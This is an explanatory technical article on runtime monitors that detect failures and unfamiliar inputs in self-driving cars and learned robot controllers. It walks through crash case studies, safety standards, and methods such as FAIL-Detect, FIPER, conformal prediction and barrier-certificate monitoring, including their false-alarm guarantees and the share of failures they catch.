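On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Using the car's data, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have required more braking than the system's specifications allowed. By design, the system did not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over.

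IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that Uber's engineers had also built in a feature called "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The operator had been looking down until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

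By a rough calculation, immediate braking might have slowed the car from about 40 mph to about 27 mph before it hit her. At its original speed, the car covered some 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. The calculation assumes that the brakes would have taken half a second to act and then slowed the car by 7 metres per second squared.

The delay was only one of several failures. The car repeatedly changed how it classified her, which kept it from tracking her path, and Volvo's own automatic braking was switched off during the test. The NTSB also criticised Uber's decision to remove a second operator from its test cars. Suppressing false alarms is much riskier if the only backup is a person who may not be paying attention.

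Regulators treat needless braking as a safety problem. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Two years later, it adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking and includes two tests for false activation. The car drives over a steel plate in one test and between two parked cars in the other. In both, the system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would produce. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in many other countries, requires makers to design systems that avoid braking when no collision is imminent. The two US tests cover only specific situations and don't limit how often a car may brake needlessly on the road.

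The third case involved requests for human help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cut affected 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025), which also describes videos of Waymo cars stopped at or in the middle of junctions with their hazard lights on. Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

The cars' software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks remote staff to confirm the decision. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that replies came late, which added to the congestion. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025),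 gives the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled lights as the main causes of the gridlock.

Future Transport-News reports that Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in an earlier stage of deployment, and that they had worked in smaller incidents. A request for confirmation does similar harm to a false alarm if the car would have made the right decision anyway, though it isn't strictly one, since the car may really be uncertain.

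The case also shows the danger of staffing for average demand. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars each send one help request an hour and each request takes a minute to answer. About 17 people would be busy at any time. If a power cut raised the rate to ten requests per car an hour, the fleet would need at least 167. Any monitor that sends help requests in unfamiliar conditions has the same problem, because a storm or a power cut makes conditions unfamiliar for the whole fleet at once.

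Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is hard if the system treats every car as independent. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo later announced an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so they can make more of these decisions without help.

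### What the rules require

None of the main international rules for vehicle security and safety sets a maximum false-alarm rate for an anomaly detector. They require carmakers to manage risks and justify their choices, but let carmakers set most numerical limits.

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to take measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks on their vehicles, and to keep data that helps them analyse attacks. They must also monitor for attacks after a car has gone on sale and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't prescribe a particular detector or reaction to an alarm. ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering process behind this work, from assessing threats to evaluating security events and responding to incidents. Too many false alarms would make that process harder, but the standard sets no limit on them.

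ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. One of its numerical targets is that, for the most safety-critical functions, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours. That target doesn't apply to the statistical errors of a detector that is working as designed. The standard also requires engineers to consider how quickly a system must detect a fault and reach a safe state, which limits how much delay is acceptable in a monitor.

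ISO 21448 covers errors that occur without any fault, such as a camera system braking because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The developer must define an acceptable level of remaining risk and provide evidence that the system meets it. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from 2024, adds guidance for components that use AI, including how to specify, test and monitor them, but it doesn't set a general false-alarm limit either.

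A carmaker that wanted a bus detector to brake the car would therefore have to work out its own limit on false alarms, and that limit could be extremely strict. Suppose it accepted one needless emergency stop in 10 million hours of driving. A detector that judged one-second windows would then need a false-positive rate of one in 36 billion. To demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence by driving alone, the carmaker would need about 30 million hours without a false alarm.

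## How do normal-data-only monitors for learned controllers work, and what do they guarantee?

Like a detector on the CAN bus, a monitor for a learned controller computes an anomaly score and compares it with a threshold, but its inputs are camera images, the positions of a robot's joints, or the controller's next planned movements. Many of these monitors have a mathematical limit on false alarms. That limit applies to successful runs under familiar conditions and doesn't restrict how many failures the monitor may miss.

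### Pooling evidence from several images

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) presents monitors for neural networks that process a car's camera images. In one of the paper's simulations, a braking controller relies on a network's estimate of the distance to a stopped car ahead. The 8,160 training images showed little or no rain. In a test run with heavier rain, the estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres and the car crashed.

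They tried two anomaly scores. One is the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, a relative of the autoencoders used on the bus that can produce several slightly different reconstructions of the same image. The other comes from a neural-network version of support vector data description, the method that fits a sphere around normal data. Training pulls the network's output φ(x) for normal images towards a fixed centre c, and the score is the squared distance from that centre:

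score = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Cai and Koutsoukos convert each score into a p-value, the share of 2,040 calibration images that score at least as high. Raising an alarm at every low p-value would cause false alarms, because ordinary images sometimes score high too. In one run in familiar weather, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, and the p-values stayed low until the car had passed it.

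The monitor therefore combines several p-values, p₁ to p_N, into one number:

M = ∫₀¹ (ε p₁^(ε−1)) × … × (ε p_N^(ε−1)) dε

The integral averages over all values of ε, so the developer doesn't have to choose one. With ε fixed at 0.5, each factor is 0.5/√p, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and about 0.56 for a p-value of 0.8. Ten p-values of 0.01 give a product of nearly 10 million. If only one of the ten is 0.01 and the rest are 0.8, the product is about 0.03, so a single odd value has little effect.

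The autoencoder version computes its p-values from several reconstructions of one image, then accumulates the evidence over successive images. The sphere version computes them from the most recent images (ten in Cai and Koutsoukos's example). Consecutive camera images resemble each other, so these p-values are not independent, and M has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. The researchers searched for alarm settings that worked well on 200 simulated drives, 92 of which contained out-of-distribution rain. They note that a developer could choose the settings from normal data alone.

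They also tried weighting each part of the image by its influence on the network's output, so that an odd detail in the background would count for less. They had acknowledged in an earlier version of the work, *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), that an out-of-distribution input doesn't necessarily cause a large error, and the weighting addresses part of this problem.

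### FAIL-Detect

Many robots that handle objects learn by imitation. A neural network trains on recordings of people operating the robot by remote control. The network uses image features and joint positions to plan a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few, and then the network plans again.

A learned controller can fail in many ways. In a simulated task where a robot had to put a square nut on a peg, the same controller dropped the nut early in some runs and late in others. In other runs, it left the nut tilted on the peg or never picked it up. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, a monitor that needs no recordings of such failures. It learns a score from successful demonstrations and sets the threshold using further successful rollouts.

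The team compared several scores, and the most consistent was a new one called logpZO. It relies on flow matching, a technique for training a network to turn data into random noise or noise into data. It works as follows:

1. In training, take an observation O from a successful demonstration and some random noise Z, and mix them in a random proportion s between 0 and 1: O[s] = O + s(Z − O).
2. Train the network f to predict the direction from the observation to the noise: f(O[s], s) ≈ Z − O.
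3. In operation, take a new observation and move one full step in the predicted direction: Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).
4. Use the squared length of the result, ‖Ẑ‖², as the anomaly score.

Xu and colleagues reason that a familiar observation should end up close to typical noise, while an unfamiliar one may end up far from zero, where noise is improbable. With a single step, the score can also be understood as a kind of reconstruction error. At s = 0 the network's input contains no noise, so if the noise in training was independent of the observations, the network's best prediction of the noise is its average, which is zero. The ideal output is then −O, and the score measures how far the actual output is from it. Training teaches the network to output −O only for observations like those in the demonstrations.

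Random network distillation, another score that did well, uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so its outputs have no meaning. The predictor network learns to copy those outputs on successful demonstrations. For an observation O and planned actions A, the score is the squared difference between them:

score = ‖target(A, O) − predictor(A, O)‖²

The predictor has practised only on normal inputs, so it tends to copy the target badly on anything else.

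Both scores use only the two most recent observations, so they are fast but miss slow changes. On a graphics processor, logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step, while the earlier method STAC took 1.45 seconds because it samples 256 possible plans at every step and compares them with the previous ones. Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether its gripper was open, than on the camera images.

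Normal scores can rise and fall during a task, so FAIL-Detect uses a different threshold at each moment. It divides the successful calibration rollouts into two groups. The first group supplies the average score μ(t) at each time t. For each rollout j in the second group, the monitor finds the largest rise above that average:

D_j = largest value over the whole rollout of (score_j(t) − μ(t)) / w(t)

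The weight w(t) can make the band wider at times when normal scores vary more. (Xu and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, which would measure how far scores fall below the average. This is probably a slip.) The threshold is then

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h × w(t)

where h is the value that 95% of the D_j do not exceed.

### What FIPER changes

A robot can often cope with an unfamiliar observation. FIPER, the monitor introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), therefore raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the controller's planned actions are uncertain.

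FIPER scores observations with random network distillation, feeding both networks the controller's internal representation of the image. A visual change that hardly affects this representation therefore has little effect on the score.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the controller produce many plans for the same observation. For each future time step, it divides the space of possible positions into cells and counts the share of plans, p_c, that fall in each cell c. The entropy for that step is

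entropy = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

and the score is the sum over all the steps. Entropy suits this purpose better than the spread of the plans. Suppose that a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. If half its plans go left and half go right, they lie far apart, but the entropy is only 1 bit, and either choice may be fine. If the plans are scattered evenly over 16 cells, the entropy is 4 bits, which suggests that the controller has no clear plan.

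FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window, so a single odd time step matters less. Römer and colleagues found that a score from one time step flagged most successful rollouts as failures. Adding up scores since the start of the rollout caught failures late, mostly because failed rollouts last longer and so accumulate higher totals.

Like two bus detectors that must agree, FIPER misses any failure that shows only one of the two signs. An example might be a robot that confidently picks up the wrong object. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, call FIPER's combination rule brittle and note that such mistakes often involve normal movements and only subtle changes in the image. Their monitor tracks the objects in the scene and compares their paths and relative motion with those in successful demonstrations.

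### Conformal prediction: the ranking argument

FAIL-Detect, FIPER and Robot-WATCHDOG set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms without assuming a particular distribution of scores. Conformal prediction generalises the 1/(n + 1) rule for a threshold at the highest calibration score.

A study of surgical robots from 2026 is a simple example. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a network on successful demonstrations to predict how the camera image should change after the robot's commands. The anomaly score measures how poorly the actual image fits that prediction. For each task, they set the threshold using 19 successful rollouts:

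1. Record only the highest score in each calibration rollout.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful rollout.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Now suppose that the robot completes another successful rollout under the same conditions. Its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 rollouts, from lowest to highest. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks above k, so

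chance of a false alarm ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 19 rollouts and α = 5%, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. With 99 rollouts, k would be 95, so the threshold would be the fifth-highest score.

This 5% limit applies to a whole rollout, however many times the monitor checks the robot, because each rollout is represented by its highest score. A limit of 5% per frame would be far weaker. Over 100 independent frames, it would allow at least one false alarm in 99.4% of successful runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applies the same highest-score rule to controllers trained for many tasks.

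Even a 5% limit on false alarms per rollout can allow frequent false alarms. A robot that repeats a 30-second task completes 120 runs an hour, so the limit would allow six false alarms in that time on average. Huang and colleagues also calibrate two cameras separately, one fixed and one on the robot's wrist. If an alarm from either camera stopped the robot, the limit for the pair would be 10%.

### When the limit applies

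The ranking argument assumes that the calibration rollouts and the new one are exchangeable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this to mean that reordering the scores would not change their joint probability distribution. The frames within a rollout aren't exchangeable, because neighbouring frames are alike and a task has a beginning and an end. Separate rollouts under the same conditions can be, so these methods treat a whole rollout as one case.

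Like the 1/(n + 1) rule, the limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 19 independent rollouts and a threshold at the highest score, the true false-alarm rate has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, the developer would need 59 successful rollouts.

Published monitors don't always meet the conditions for their stated false-alarm limits. Rolland and colleagues describe their false-alarm level as approximate because they use a plain percentile of the calibration scores, without the correction from n to n + 1. With 20 rollouts and a target of 5%, the plain percentile could be the 19th-lowest score, which allows false alarms in up to 2 of 21 runs, or 9.5%. The formulas printed for the time-varying bands of FAIL-Detect and FIPER omit the same correction. The omission matters less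 as the calibration set grows.

FIPER's tests on real robots used only ten successful rollouts per task, so the lowest limit that the ranking argument can give is 1/11, or 9.1%. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten target levels from 1% to 10%, of which at most one, 10%, could have been guaranteed. They also trained the observation score on the calibration rollouts, though they acknowledge that the proof requires separate ones. Networks usually give lower scores to data they were trained on, so this could make the threshold too low and cause extra false alarms.

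FIPER's best results come from a threshold that the proof doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues tried three kinds: a constant threshold, a band like FAIL-Detect's, and a simpler one that treats each time step separately. The proof covers the first two, because both take account of the most extreme moment in each rollout. The third gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, but it raised an alarm in about 35% of successful test rollouts. Some of those rollouts took place under changed conditions, where none of the three thresholds has a guarantee.

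### What the limit leaves out

The limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee any level of recall. If a monitor ignored the robot and gave each rollout a random score, a threshold from 19 successful rollouts would still keep false alarms to 5% on average, but the monitor would catch only 5% of failures. The ranking argument doesn't involve failures. Römer and colleagues note that their bound concerns FIPER's ability to recognise successes, and that a similar result for failures would require examples of failures.

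The limit on false alarms also no longer holds when conditions change, because new rollouts are then not exchangeable with the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which describes a monitor for two-armed robots, lists a changed environment, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as common causes. It concludes that such guarantees don't strictly hold in deployment.

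Xu and colleagues observed the effect on real robots. In one task, a robot that had trained with white and grey towels had to wipe up a spill with a green one. In another, it had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, next to an unfamiliar blue spatula. With thresholds from the original conditions, most scores became less accurate, and in some cases nearly every successful rollout raised an alarm. The team suggests that even the successful rollouts were slower or jerkier than before, and that some should perhaps count as failures.

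The proposed remedy is to recalibrate with successful rollouts from the new setting. This is feasible in a factory that switches to different towels, but not for a car on its first flooded road, because the monitor would need the new threshold before anyone had collected the data to set it.

Time-varying thresholds are also less reliable when a robot works more slowly in a new setting, because the monitor compares its score with the threshold for the wrong stage of the task. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold for this reason, and restricts its guarantee to successful rollouts under familiar conditions.

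Changing the controller can also invalidate the limit. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an updated control policy may change the distribution of future scores. A manufacturer that retrains its robots monthly would therefore need new calibration rollouts each month, or a method that accounts for the change.

### Testing a safety certificate instead

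Some monitors test a different assumption. They check whether a mathematical argument for the controller's safety still holds, whether or not the inputs look familiar. One such argument uses a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. As Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, define it, B must meet three conditions:

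- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

If all three hold, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most B(x₀), the value of B in the starting state. For example, a robot that starts in a state where B is 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. If B had more than a 2% chance of reaching 1, its expected value would have to rise above 0.02 at some point.

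Engineers can train a neural network to serve as B, but it may break the third condition in states missing from the training data, or after the robot or its surroundings change. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) explains that checking the certificate during operation may reveal a problem before the system reaches an unsafe state, whereas a monitor that looks only for unsafe states cannot. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) uses formal proof to verify parts of a neural certificate while the system runs, and demonstrates the method on a simulated satellite rendezvous.

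Cao and colleagues use a statistical test that works like a series of bets against the certificate. The monitor starts with one unit of evidence, M(0) = 1, and updates it after each step:

M(t + 1) = M(t) × (1 + λ(t) × (B(x(t + 1)) − B(x(t))))

The stake λ(t) must be fixed before the next state is known, and it must lie between 0 and 1/B(x(t)), a range that keeps M from becoming negative. With a stake of 10, the evidence grows by 10% if B rises by 0.01 and shrinks by 10% if B falls by 0.01. The monitor raises the stake when B has recently been rising steadily and sets it to zero when B has been falling.

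If the certificate is valid, B doesn't rise on average, so no betting strategy can make M grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then gives

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. The 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm holds for the whole run, however often the monitor checks and whenever the run ends. The monitor needs no calibration rollouts, and the new run doesn't have to resemble earlier ones. But the monitor requires a barrier function and knowledge of the system's state, which a camera image alone may not provide. The limit applies to each run separately. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% over 100 runs, an operator could allow 0.05% for each, which raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 2,000.

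A false alarm here means an alarm while the certificate is valid, so an alarm during a successful run is not necessarily false. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues disturbed a system so that its certificate no longer held. The monitor raised an alarm in about 47% of the runs, although none of them became unsafe. These alarms were correct about the certificate, but stopping the system in response would have been unnecessary.

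Cao and colleagues stress that the monitor doesn't predict unsafe states, and that a system may approach one without triggering an alarm if its movements remain consistent with the certificate. An image unlike any in the training data also triggers no alarm unless the barrier value starts to rise.

They also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a large pretrained network that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing its hand with a constant force, and counted a run as unsafe if the hand left a defined box. Without intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs became unsafe, compared with 19 when the monitor's alarms stopped the arm. In some of those 19, the hand left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm.

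To get alarms early enough, the team accepted a weaker guarantee against false alarms. At α = 10%, the standard threshold is 10 throughout the run, but theirs started at about 3.7 and rose to 10 over 300 steps. By their formula, this raises the limit on the chance of a false alarm from 10% to about 27% per run, though the monitor raised no alarms in the runs without a fault.

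## Do these monitors catch failures, or only unfamiliar inputs?

Monitors trained only on successful runs catch many kinds of failure in learned controllers. In published tests on robots, the share of failures caught ranges from under half to more than 95%, depending on the method, the task and the camera position. The monitors also often raise false alarms when conditions change harmlessly, and they tend to miss failures in which everything they measure looks normal.

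### Unfamiliar, wrong and unsafe

A monitor could look for three things: an input unlike the training data, a wrong output from the controller, or an unsafe outcome for the whole system. These often occur together. On a flooded road, for example, an unfamiliar image may lead to a wrong steering angle, which may take the car into oncoming traffic. But each can occur without the other two.

| What goes wrong | Example | What stays normal |
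|---|---|---|
| Only the input is unfamiliar | A robot trained with white and grey towels wipes up a spill with a green one | The robot moves correctly and finishes the task |
| Only the output is wrong | A steering network computes a poor angle for one ordinary image and corrects it on the next | The road looks familiar, and the car stays in its lane |
| Only the outcome is unsafe | Another driver runs into the back of the car at a red light | The front camera shows an ordinary junction, and the controller is right to wait |

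Studies of robots usually measure whether the robot completed its task. A robot that leaves a nut tilted on a peg counts as a failure even though it hurt no one, while one that nearly hits a person and then finishes the job counts as a success. Recall in these studies is therefore the share of failed tasks that the monitor detects, not the share of accidents.

### A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs

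*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs misses a neural network's errors on familiar ones, and it needlessly rejects the many unfamiliar inputs that the network gets right.

It is also unclear which inputs should count as unfamiliar. One of the team's networks sorts small photographs of animals and vehicles into ten classes, and it classifies 93.7% of the original test images correctly. As the researchers brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the images look different but the network still classifies four out of five correctly, so whether a monitor should reject them is a matter of judgement.

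To find out how much the mismatch matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They tested it in 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks. Some sets showed new kinds of object, some contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and some contained images altered to fool the network.

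A network can't correctly classify a new kind of object if it has no class for it, so a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs should catch errors best on new objects. Even on those, its median recall was below 93%, so it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on the other two kinds of image.

A short calculation explains why. Let q be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, e₁ the network's error rate on them, and e₂ its error rate on familiar inputs. For a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs,

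share of errors caught = (q × e₁) / (q × e₁ + (1 − q) × e₂)

share of alarms that are correct = e₁

At the second brightness step, the network is wrong about 44.8% of the brightened images and 6.3% of the originals. If half of all images are brightened, the detector catches 88% of the errors, and 45% of its alarms are correct. If only one image in 100 is brightened, it catches 7% of the errors, because nearly all of them occur on original images. Test sets with many unfamiliar images can therefore make such a monitor look much more useful than it would be in ordinary operation.

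Researchers often test detectors for automated driving by adding artificial fog or rain to road images and measuring how well the detectors separate the altered images from the originals. Detectors that measure an image's distance from the training images tend to do better on these tests than those that use reconstruction error. But a high score doesn't show that a detector flags the images on which the car would steer wrongly.

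The choice of test can change which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors and found that they ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar images than at detecting the monitored model's errors. They recommend scoring monitors on errors, which is easy to do with labelled test data.

They also suggest leaving images that the network misclassified out of the monitor's training data. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor fitted to all 50,000 learns to treat those images as normal too. When they left such images out for one simple detector, its average recall of errors rose from 75% to 77%, with precision almost unchanged at 68%.

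### The cartpole experiment

Wrong outputs and unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to unsafe outcomes. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* with the cartpole, a standard simulated test in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The team trained a small neural network as the controller and counted the system as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre.

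They then changed the strength of gravity, the pole's length or its mass, and ran 100 simulations for each setting. They calculated how likely the resulting movements would have been under the training conditions. For many settings, this likelihood fell sharply while the controller kept the pole upright. On average, the controller coped well with changes in the pole's mass, but stronger gravity and some pole lengths caused failures. A detector of unfamiliar movements would have raised alarms in many of the harmless settings as well as the harmful ones.

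The cartpole is a very simple system, and 20 steps is a short test. The experiment shows that a controller can cope with unfamiliar conditions, but not how often a car or robot would.

Lin and colleagues propose to predict unsafe outcomes directly. For the cartpole, the safety margin at time t is

margin(t) = smallest value, over the next 20 steps, of min(12 − |pole angle|, 2.4 − |cart position|)

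A positive margin means the system stays safe. A second network predicts future movements, and the monitor raises an alarm if the margin might fall to zero or below, allowing for prediction error.

To set that allowance, the team uses adaptive conformal prediction, which doesn't assume that new conditions resemble the old ones. The monitor widens its error range after the true margin falls outside it and narrows the range after the margin falls inside:

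δ(t + 1) = δ(t) + γ × (δ − e(t))

Here δ is the target error rate and δ(t) is the level the monitor currently uses. A lower level gives a wider range. The value e(t) is 1 if the last range did not contain the true margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the level adjusts.

The guarantee covers only the average error rate over a long period. If the target and starting level are both 5% and γ = 0.01, the published bound allows that average to be 9.6 percentage points off target after 1,000 predictions. The errors could all come just before a crash. The method also needs a written safety rule and exact knowledge of the system's state and of nearby obstacles, which a robot that works from camera images usually lacks.

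### What the robot monitors caught

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and two with real robots. For one type of controller, they used 1,000 simulated rollouts per task under familiar conditions and 2,000 in which the camera moved up 10 centimetres partway through, as if someone had bumped it. On the real robots, they used at most 50 rollouts per condition. The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots.

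These averages appear to use whichever anomaly score did best in each setting. A developer without recordings of failures couldn't know in advance which score that would be. The most consistent score, logpZO, was among the top three in 11 of 16 simulation comparisons.

The real-robot figures also depend on very few failures. Under familiar conditions, the robot folded a towel successfully in 48 of 50 runs, so a monitor that missed one of the two failures would have a recall of 50%.

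A controller can still succeed when changed conditions make its inputs unfamiliar. With the green towel, one controller cleaned up the spill in 76% of runs and another in 52%. But in some tests with changed conditions, the original thresholds flagged nearly every successful run, so the alarms didn't separate successes from failures.

In the examples Xu and colleagues show, the alarm often comes just as something goes wrong, such as when the gripper loses a nut or a hammer slips between two robot arms. An alarm then can stop the robot from continuing, but it comes too late to prevent the drop.

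FIPER, which requires both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions, caught about 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs with the settings that worked best. Römer and colleagues also tried other thresholds, and a version that raises an alarm at either sign alone:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Constant | 59% | 13% |
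| Both signs | Band over the whole run | 72% | 16% |
| Both signs | Separate for each time step | 91% | 35% |
| Either sign | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either sign | Separate for each time step | 100% | 95% |

The last rule catches every failure because it flags nearly every run. Only the constant threshold and the band have a mathematical limit on false alarms, and FIPER misses between a quarter and two-fifths of failures when it uses them.

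Römer and colleagues chose each method's threshold type and time-window length by its results on the test runs. FIPER needs no failures for training, but the test failures influenced its settings, so they do not count as unseen under the strict standard used for attacks on the bus.

The highest recall comes from the surgical-robot study. Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts, with 20 types of failure across four tasks. With the camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6% of failures and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of successful runs. With a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace, it raised no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of failures. Many failures happen at the tip of the instrument, which the wrist camera shows up close.

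The team caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for example by forcing the gripper open or adding blood to the image. The other 90 occurred naturally, which makes them the better guide to how a monitor would perform in use. The monitor caught a smaller share of the natural failures than of the deliberate ones: 87.8% compared with 98.7% with the wrist camera, and 20.0% compared with 56.5% with the fixed camera.

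Selected results for individual failure types show which failures are hard to detect. The last column gives results for FAIL-Detect's logpZO score, which Huang and colleagues adapted to their robots.

| Failure | New monitor, wrist camera | New monitor, fixed camera | logpZO, wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood covers part of the image (needle task) | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| An extra needle appears | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
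| The gripper drops a ring | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| The ring is out of line with its post | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| The needle slips in the gripper | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| The arm drifts sideways (ring task) | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The camera image freezes | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The frozen-camera failures involve no unfamiliar images. Each repeated frame is an ordinary picture of the task, so a score for single observations has little to detect. The new monitor also uses the robot's commands, so it can detect when the picture stays still while the arm should be moving. Without the commands, it caught only 2 of the 10 frozen-camera failures with either camera. Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check may be enough for such a simple fault.

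The low false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only two alarms in 80 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 8.7%. The successful runs also included no deliberate changes to the scene or the robot, so they show little about how often the monitor would flag a harmless change, which is where FAIL-Detect had most trouble. All the tissue was synthetic, and a single operator gave the demonstrations.

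### Is unfamiliarity still worth monitoring?

The usual reply to Guérin's argument is that developers can't list every failure in advance, so they can't train a monitor to recognise failures directly. Xu and colleagues make this case for robots. Scoring a monitor on errors, as Guérin recommends, also covers only the errors in the test set.

Guérin hasn't abandoned monitoring for unfamiliar inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, treats it as one of three complementary methods. The first checks whether the system is within its intended operating conditions, such as the permitted weather for a landing. The second looks for inputs unlike the training data, and the third looks for signs that the network is making an error. Dario and colleagues call an unfamiliar input a threat, meaning that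 it could cause a failure but need not. They also say that safety authorities such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency see a need to monitor for such inputs.

We can test the reply with FIPER's results. If FIPER only detected the changes that researchers made to the task, it could do no better than a perfect detector of those changes, which would flag every run under changed conditions and no others. Römer and colleagues give the number of runs and the success rate for familiar and changed conditions in three simulated tasks, so we can calculate what that detector would score.

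| Task | Failures caught, perfect change detector | Successes flagged, perfect change detector | Failures caught, FIPER | Successes flagged, FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 92% | 66% | 75% | 43% |
| Stacking blocks | 83% | 64% | 84% | 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 54% | 42% | 98% | 56% |

In the last task, the controller failed in 60% of runs even under familiar conditions, so a perfect change detector would miss nearly half of all failures. FIPER caught almost all of the failures. Its balanced accuracy is higher than the change detector's in all three tasks (66% vs. 63% for sorting, 73% vs. 59% for stacking and 71% vs. 56% for pushing). It therefore detects more than changes in conditions, although its advantage in sorting is small and may come from the favourable choice of settings.

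Failures can make the inputs unfamiliar. A run may start with an ordinary scene, but once the robot drops a block in the wrong place, the camera shows a scene that never occurred in a successful demonstration. A monitor trained only on normal data can detect this unfamiliar scene without having learned what a dropped block looks like. This is the best argument for the approach, and it explains how the surgical monitor could catch 20 types of failure without training on any of them.

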